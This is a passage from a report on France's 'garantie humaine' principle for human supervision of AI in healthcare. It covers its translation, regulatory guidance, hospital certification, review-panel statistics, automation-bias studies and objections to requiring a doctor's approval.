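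The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, more than three months before France enacted its bioethics law, so the enacted law cannot have inspired the proposal. Ethik-IA's publications and the CCNE's opinion were already public and could have inspired it.

The expert group's influence is documented. As Brodersen and colleagues point out, Recital 7 of the Act states that it takes the group's guidelines into account. The Act mentions neither Ethik-IA nor the CCNE. French ideas may have reached Brussels through consultations or personal contacts, but the similarity of the texts is not good evidence for this. By 2019 many people working on AI ethics were asking for some form of human oversight, and their texts resemble the Act too.

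The evidence of French influence is stronger for the World Health Organization (WHO). Its June 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, recommends a "human warranty", an unusual phrase in English. This means human supervision before and after the algorithm runs, at critical points that professionals, patients and designers identify together. Gruson had also used the expression "critical points" before the deputies in September 2019. The unusual phrase and this shared detail make it very likely that the WHO borrowed the idea. However, the guidance isn't binding, and "human warranty" is a minor part of it, under responsibility and accountability. A separate principle, on autonomy, is that humans should remain in control of medical decisions.

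### Translating "garantie humaine"

The French noun *garantie* is hard to translate because it has several meanings. It can mean a warranty on a washing machine or security for a bank loan. In texts about rights, it often means a safeguard. For example, the French version of the GDPR has *garanties appropriées* where the English has "appropriate safeguards". This last sense is the closest to what Gruson and the CCNE had in mind, which was an arrangement that protects patients by keeping people involved.

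"Human guarantee" is the literal translation, and the CCNE used it in the English version of its Opinion 130. English readers may take it as a promise that the result will be correct, which no doctor can make, or that patients can always speak to a human. The second reading is partly right, because the CCNE's 2018 definition included a human contact for anyone who wanted one.

The WHO's translation, "human warranty", is more misleading. A warranty is usually a seller's promise about a product, with a remedy if it fails, so the phrase could suggest that the doctor vouches for the software and must compensate the patient if it is wrong. French liability law does not work like that, and the *garantie humaine* was never meant to make it do so.

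"Human oversight" is the most natural English translation, but readers who know the AI Act will assume it means Article 14. The translation would then settle, in Ethik-IA's favour, whether the Act contains its principle. It would also hide a distinction French writers make. *IA et Santé* (2024), a report by the think tank Terra Nova, proposes pilot regions that would use AI under a *garantie humaine médicale*. It also calls for recognition of the time doctors spend developing methods of supervision, to support the *garantie humaine*. Supervision is the means here and the *garantie humaine* is the wider aim, so translating both as "oversight" would make the proposal circular.

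The French terms are not interchangeable either. *Contrôle humain* is the official French for human oversight in the AI Act. *Contrôle* often means a check, as in a ticket inspection, so "human control" would usually be too strong in English. *Supervision humaine* is a looser term for checking and correcting a system. Renner and colleagues define *contrôle humain* as a form of active *supervision humaine*, but then treat the two as alternatives and switch between them in their recommendations. Switching terms does little harm in a guide, but it could cause a dispute over a contract. A supplier that promises *contrôle humain* may mean only that its product meets Article 14. A hospital that reads this as *supervision humaine* may expect someone to check the results, and one that reads it as *garantie humaine* may expect a review panel as well.

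In English, it is best to keep *garantie humaine* in French, with "human guarantee" in brackets at the first mention and a short explanation. "Human safeguard" would be more accurate, but it is not an established term, and readers could not easily trace it back to the French debate. "Human oversight" should be reserved for the AI Act, and "human supervision" for what people do to check a system, whatever the law requires. "Human warranty" is best used only in quotations from the WHO. A headline with no room for the French can use "human guarantee" if the text below explains it.

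## How is supervision carried out in French care, and does it protect patients?

In French care, supervision mostly means that the professional looking after the patient checks the program's result before acting on it. A few review panels of the kind Gruson proposed have also existed, but none appears to have published its results. The best evidence on whether supervision protects patients therefore comes from experiments outside France, which have had mixed results.

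French hospitals already have a lot of AI to supervise. Renner and colleagues cite a July 2025 survey by the federation of public hospitals, in which 65% of the 110 hospitals that answered used AI in routine work. Hospitals with AI may have been more likely to answer, and the figure doesn't show how many used it for diagnosis.

Doctors may also know little about how good these programs are, because many AI systems fall outside the assessments the HAS carries out to inform reimbursement decisions. According to the HAS's *IA en contexte de soins* (2025), people may therefore use a system without fully knowing its performance or limits, or avoid a good one for the same reason.

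### What the HAS and the CNIL advise

The two authorities published their joint guide on 27 November 2026, nine days after adopting it. Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, describes its eleven sheets for hospitals and practices, which range from internal governance to ending the use of a system. They apply to any AI used in care, whether or not it is a medical device. Each sheet sets out the law, then gives practical principles, some marked as priorities.

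The recommendations below come from the February draft, and the final wording may differ. AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026) lists the draft's public consultation as running from 5 March to 16 April.

Under the draft, even a well-validated system needs human supervision, and the supervisor must have the training, information and means to do it properly. For decisions with a large effect on care, such as whether to perform an invasive procedure, a human should review every result. For non-clinical uses, reviewing sensitive or risky cases is enough. The draft does not say how much review minor clinical decisions need, such as when to repeat a blood test.

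Renner and colleagues admit that no standard exists for how to supervise. They leave open what specialty the supervisor should have, when the check should happen and what share of cases it should cover. They want each hospital to answer such questions in its own protocols, with alert thresholds and named responsibilities. They suggest that the learned societies of the medical specialties help write these protocols.

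The advice is more concrete for programs that write up consultations. A professional who was present must check the report, because a medical secretary who was not in the room cannot tell whether the program has invented a symptom.

The draft also recommends regular audits of cases the program missed, which doctors are less likely to notice than false alarms. Under the draft, hospitals should record whether the professional followed each result and monitor figures such as the share of false alarms that humans corrected.

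### AI in hospital certification

The guide creates no new obligations, but certification gives hospitals another reason to follow it. Every French hospital must undergo periodic certification by the HAS, which sends experts to assess the quality of its care. Since September 2025, the assessment has included two criteria on AI. One concerns AI without a medical purpose that a hospital uses to improve its organisation.

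The criterion on medical devices in the 2027 version of HAS's manual, *Certification des établissements de santé pour la qualité des soins*, requires hospitals to keep an inventory of their AI devices with an analysis of their risks. Hospitals must also train users, report malfunctions and act on them. Professionals must inform patients, much as article L. 4001-3 requires.

The hospital must also have a quality control process that involves human supervision of the devices in real use. This is probably the closest any French public requirement comes to the *garantie humaine* as a review over time. But the criterion does not specify how many cases to review or how often, and it does not require patient representatives to take part. A hospital that discussed its AI incidents once a year could argue that it complied. Certification also does not cover doctors' private practices.

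### The Ethik-IA certificate and the review panels

Ethik-IA offers its own certificate, which it launched on 1 February 2023 with the Digital Medical Hub, a spin-off of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). According to French Healthcare's *The Digital Medical Hub of the AP-HP and Ethik IA…* (2023), the certificate was to apply to all the health innovations the Hub was developing within AP-HP and serve as a benchmark for other hospitals.

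The certificate concerns how people supervise a system, from its design to its use on patients. Gruson did not expect it to be very demanding for most French companies. He said they generally had oversight mechanisms already and only needed to reinforce, formalise and make them traceable so that a regulator could audit them. But if most companies can qualify mainly by documenting what they already do, the certificate is weak evidence that their programs are accurate or that doctors notice the programs' mistakes.

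There seems to be no public figure for how many systems have obtained it. Gruson also promoted it by telling French Healthcare that the principle in the 2021 act requires health professionals and patient representatives to oversee both the design and use of AI. Article L. 4001-3 contains no such requirement. Ethik-IA had become a company in 2019, so it had a commercial interest in this reading.

Before the launch of the European label for garantie humaine, Ethik-IA had set up eleven pilot schemes in fields such as radiology, dental health and the monitoring of drug side effects. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) describes panels of users, patient representatives and suppliers that review files after the event. The panel Gruson described to the deputies in 2018 did not include suppliers. A supplier on the panel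 can correct a fault quickly once it is found, but it also helps to judge its own product. In 2019 the CCNE had asked for independent authorities to give such guarantees.

Published results would help show whether this matters. A panel could report how many files it read, how many errors it found and what the hospital changed afterwards, without identifying any patient.

### What a panel can find in 25 files

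Even an independent panel can miss errors if it reviews only a small sample of files. Suppose that a program errs in 2% of cases and that a panel draws 25 files at random. The chance that all 25 are correct is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the panel has only about a 40% chance of drawing even one error. Over six meetings, or 150 files, that chance rises to about 95%.

So the panel will almost certainly find an error within a year, provided it can recognise one. A single missed fracture in a child might prompt the hospital to check whether the program performs poorly on children's bones.

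It is much harder to tell whether the program is getting worse. If the error rate doubles to 4%, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new X-ray machine, the panel should expect six errors in 150 files instead of three. But chance alone often produces a difference of that size, as the table shows.

| Errors found in 150 files | Chance if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
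| 3 or fewer | 65% | 15% |
| 4 to 6 | 32% | 46% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 39% |

With an alarm threshold of seven errors, the panel would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss the doubling about six times in ten. With a threshold of four, it would catch most doublings but would also raise a false alarm in about one out of three years when the program had not changed. The panel would need roughly 400 files to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 150 files a year, reviewing that many would take more than two and a half years.

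These figures overstate the panel's performance, because they are calculated as if it already knew the original rate was exactly 2% and recognised every error. Someone rechecking an X-ray can miss the same faint fracture that was missed the first time.

Gruson's panel would also examine adverse events, which is a better way to find errors than reviewing random files. But because those cases are chosen for having gone wrong, the panel cannot use them to estimate how often errors occur. It needs the random files for that, and there are too few of them.

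Hospitals could get much larger numbers from the records the draft guide recommends. If doctors note whether they followed each result, a hospital with 20,000 X-rays a year will soon see a change in how often they disagree with the program. But the change may be hard to interpret, since disagreements could become rarer either because the program has improved or because doctors have stopped checking its results. Hospitals could test this by showing doctors old images with deliberately wrong AI results and counting how many they correct.

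### Do doctors catch the machine's errors?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the researchers put deliberate errors into the other group's advice on three of the cases.

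The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 percentage points. This is worrying because training is the usual remedy, and these doctors had more of it than most hospitals are likely to offer.

The trial was small, and its program was wrong half the time, which is far worse than anything a hospital should buy. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from believing bad advice.

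In an older experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 45%.

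These experiments test whether a human catches errors. Hospitals also want to know whether patients do better when doctors and AI work together, and the results on that question are more encouraging. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two forms of breast screening. In the standard form, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the images with the program's help, and two read those with the highest scores.

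Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, and that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI-supported screening was at least no worse.

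The Swedish results are compatible with the laboratory ones. A good program makes few errors, so patients can benefit overall even if radiologists miss many of them. But the trial does not show how much the remaining radiologist contributed, because it had no group without a radiologist.

### Four objections

In autumn 2026, a French doctors' union warned that doctors could be reduced to a signature. This is the same worry as Gruson's *presse-bouton*, and the experiments suggest that it is justified. The usual reply is that the rules already require more than a signature, since the GDPR requires meaningful human involvement and the draft guide requires training and proper means. But no rule sets how much time a doctor must have for each image, so a hospital that buys a program to save time may be tempted to cut the time doctors spend checking its results.

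Some of the draft's advice could make this worse. Under the draft, doctors who disagree with the program would record their reasons where necessary. The hospital can learn from those records, but a tired doctor will find it quicker to agree. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by asking doctors to write down their own opinion before they see the program's result. That takes more time, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

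The oncologist Jean-Emmanuel Bibault went further in October 2026 and said that the *garantie humaine* "is not the solution". One argument for that conclusion is that a human can make a good program's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the human alone was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone was better. The second situation will become more common as programs improve.

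This is a serious objection to having a doctor approve each result, but a weaker one to reviewing a program's record, because someone still has to find out whether the program performs better than the doctor, and for which patients. An average also hides the cases where a doctor has information the program lacks, such as that the patient had surgery on the same wrist last year.

Another objection is that professionals remain fully responsible when they use AI, even though a hospital doctor may not have chosen the program and cannot measure its error rate from a few cases a day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest to the machine takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Defenders of the rule can answer that responsibility gives doctors a reason to stay alert and to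 refuse bad tools. That argument holds for a doctor in private practice who buys her own software. In a hospital, it would be fairer to judge doctors on how they handled the individual case, and the hospital on its choice of program, its training and its monitoring.

The last objection is that the principle may forbid safe automation, such as screening without a radiologist, which the draft guide considers contrary to current rules. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 have cancer. The program clears 6,000 images, including that of one woman with cancer. A radiologist would have to read all 6,000 to have a chance of finding her. If the radiologist wrongly suspected cancer in 1% of the others, about 60 healthy women would be called back for more tests. The radiologist might save more lives by spending those hours on the other 4,000 images.

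Hospitals can gain some of this time within the present rules. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a similar scheme should be lawful in France. The case for letting the program clear some mammograms alone depends on it missing cancer in only one woman in 6,000. A panel could not confirm that rate by reviewing 150 of the cleared images, because it would have only a 2.5% chance of drawing the missed case. To do so, the hospital would have to follow all the cleared women and count the cancers that appeared later.

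Renner and colleagues do not rule out such screening. They would require hospitals to set acceptable rates of missed cases and false alarms, and to monitor them over time. They also want a national strategy that does not widen inequalities in care, drawn up with advice from the medical specialties and patient representatives. They suggest considering whether the public fund for medical accidents should compensate patients harmed by a wrong result when nobody was at fault.
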